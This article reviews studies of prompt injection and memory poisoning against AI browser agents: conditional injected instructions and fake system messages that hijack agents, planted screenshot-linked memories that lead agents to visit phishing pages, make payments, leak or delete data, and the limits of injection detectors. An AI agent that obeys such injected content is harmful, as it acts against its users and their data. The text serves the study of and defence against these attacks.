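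Repeating the user's goal at every step gave no protection. With the normal browser, GPT-5.2 followed the fake system message in 22.3 percent of runs when the goal appeared once and in 25.2 percent when it appeared with every page.

### Did difficulty make the agents easier to hijack?

Zou and colleagues call the rise during malfunctions "frustration exploitation". They propose that an agent that runs into trouble is more likely to follow a questionable instruction if it seems to offer a way out. But their tests changed two other things at the same time.

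The instruction itself applied only when the agent was struggling. In a normal browser that condition often went unmet, and an agent that ignored the instruction was simply reading it correctly. The faulty browser met the condition in most runs. The success rate is a product:

success rate = P(condition met) × P(agent follows | condition met)

If the condition held in 10 percent of normal runs and 90 percent of faulty ones, and the agent followed the instruction 36 percent of the time when it did, the success rates would be 3.6 and 32.4 percent, almost exactly those of GPT-5-mini. These inputs are invented, but they show that the whole rise could occur even if the agent were no more likely to follow the instruction when the condition holds.

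The larger step budget also gave the agent more chances to act. GPT-5-mini took an average of 7.7 steps in the normal browser and 17.7 in the faulty one. If the chance of success per step stayed constant, the extra steps would raise its success rate from 3.6 to about 8 percent, so they can account for only a small part of the increase.

The other two types of instruction could help separate these explanations, because they applied as soon as the agent was about to act on the target site. GPT-5.2 followed the fake system message in 22.3 percent of normal runs, almost the same rate as for the conditional instruction under malfunction (23.4 percent). So GPT-5.2 followed an instruction whose condition was usually met at a high rate, even without a malfunction.

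GPT-5-mini fits the frustration explanation better. It followed the other two types of instruction in less than 5 percent of normal runs, even though their conditions were nearly always met. Difficulty may have made the model more compliant, or an instruction that offered help with a real problem may have been more persuasive than one that demanded obedience. The instructions differed in wording as well as in their conditions.

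Zou and colleagues did not report the other two types under malfunction. Testing them would be useful, because their rates should rise too if difficulty makes an agent easier to hijack in general. A second useful test would keep the faulty browser but tie the instruction to a harmless event that happens equally often in the faulty and working browsers, with the same step budget in both.

The agents' written reasoning gives little support for either view. A language model judged that GPT-5-mini had clearly diagnosed a fault in 1.1 percent of its faulty runs, and GPT-5.2 in 7.4 percent. An agent could notice that its clicks weren't working without explaining why, so these figures don't measure how often it considered the condition met, or anything like frustration.

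With a normal browser and no injection, no model completed more than 17 percent of these tasks. Most agents would at times have repeated actions or stalled even without any faults, which may have met the condition in some of the normal runs.

### Memories retrieved by screenshot

Browser agents can also search their memory by image. The software compares the current screenshot with stored ones and returns the closest matches, along with any text linked to them. In *MemVenom*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on this kind of memory using three browser agents, including SeeAct, and four models that can read images. For the attack to work, a page in the later task must contain a particular visual mark that makes the screenshot resemble the planted memory.

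The attacker in this study writes entries directly into the memory, so the results don't measure how a web page could get them there. They do distinguish between retrieving an entry and acting on it, and the table gives the rates for GPT-5.4 running SeeAct.

| Injected goal | Retrieved | Acted on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a phishing page | 90.7% | 88.2% | 80.0% |
| Make an unauthorised payment | 97.3% | 29.4% | 28.6% |
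| Disclose private data | 99.5% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Delete or damage data | 96.6% | 90.9% | 87.8% |

The retrieval rate exceeded 90 percent in 47 of the 48 combinations of agent, model and goal. The action rate varied much more, from 29 to 100 percent. GPT-5.4 seems to have been much less likely to make a payment than to delete data when it ran SeeAct, but the payment figure corresponds to only 5 of 17 runs.

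The combined rates in the last column are products of the rates from two separate tests, not counts of complete attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that, in a variant of the attack without the part that triggers retrieval, the agent retrieved the memory in 0 percent of runs and acted on it in 94 percent. Both figures can be true only if the researchers supplied the memory directly when they measured action.

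Two simple safeguards lowered the combined rate in the tests on SeeAct. Fixed safety rules reduced it from 94 to 78 percent, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, reduced it to 76 percent. On another of the three agents, Llama Guard lowered the rate from 80 to 51 percent.

### Why legitimate use of memory looks like an attack

Developers can try to detect poisoned memories by checking the text an agent reads or its later actions. Dash and colleagues tested four existing injection detectors on the text. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless text. It caught 84 percent of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43 percent of those that resembled ordinary facts or past experience. An attack of the latter kind could be a plausible statement about a company's login page, which need not look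 like an instruction.

A poisoned memory does harm only when the agent acts on it, so the agent's behaviour might seem a better guide. Leong (2026) studied attacks that make tool-calling agents send information to an address stored in memory, in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. If the agent can get that address only by looking it up, every successful attack must contain a memory lookup followed by a message. All 289 successful attacks in the control tests contained this sequence.

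A legitimate request often produces the same sequence of actions as an injected instruction. When a user asks an agent to send the monthly report to the accountant, the agent looks up the accountant's address in memory and sends the email. The two cases differ only in who put the address into memory, which a list of actions doesn't show.

Leong tested 13 models in 4,160 runs and found that a detector based on this sequence would wrongly flag 24.7 to 57.6 percent of harmless runs, depending on the model. If 1 percent of 10,000 runs were attacks and the detector caught all 100, it would also flag about 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless runs at the lowest false-alarm rate. Fewer than 4 percent of its alarms would then be real. An earlier version of the paper recommended the sequence as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that recommendation.

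Checking the recipient doesn't solve the problem either. In one test, a rule against outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders. A rule that required both an outside address and the suspicious sequence still flagged 45 percent of them.

A real attack can also lack this sequence. If the software adds memories to the input automatically, as HERMES does, the log of the agent's actions contains no lookup. Developers can fix this by having the software log its own retrievals, but that would not remove the false alarms.

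A detector needs a record of where each memory came from. Dash and colleagues recommend storing the source with every entry, so that software can give less weight to text from a website than to something the user said. That record would also have to carry over to summaries and later copies. Otherwise, text written by a stranger would lose its source label the first time the agent rewrote it.

### Reports from released products

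Dash and colleagues cite reports of memory poisoning outside the laboratory, involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. They describe these incidents only briefly and don't discuss whether the companies fixed the problems. None of the three products is an AI browser.

Released browser agents have had related problems. Zou and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude for Chrome may follow instructions hidden in web pages, and a researcher's 2025 report that OpenAI's Operator could take in hostile content while carrying out a user's task. Both concern injections in web content during a task, not instructions later retrieved from memory. Zou and colleagues also say that ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet make the risk pressing, but they tested research agents on copies of websites.

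These reports therefore describe no confirmed case of a web page planting a lasting instruction in a released AI browser's memory, and no fix for one. Blocking the page, or updating the browser to stop new instructions from entering memory, would leave the old ones in place, along with any copies the agent has made, until somebody finds and deletes them.
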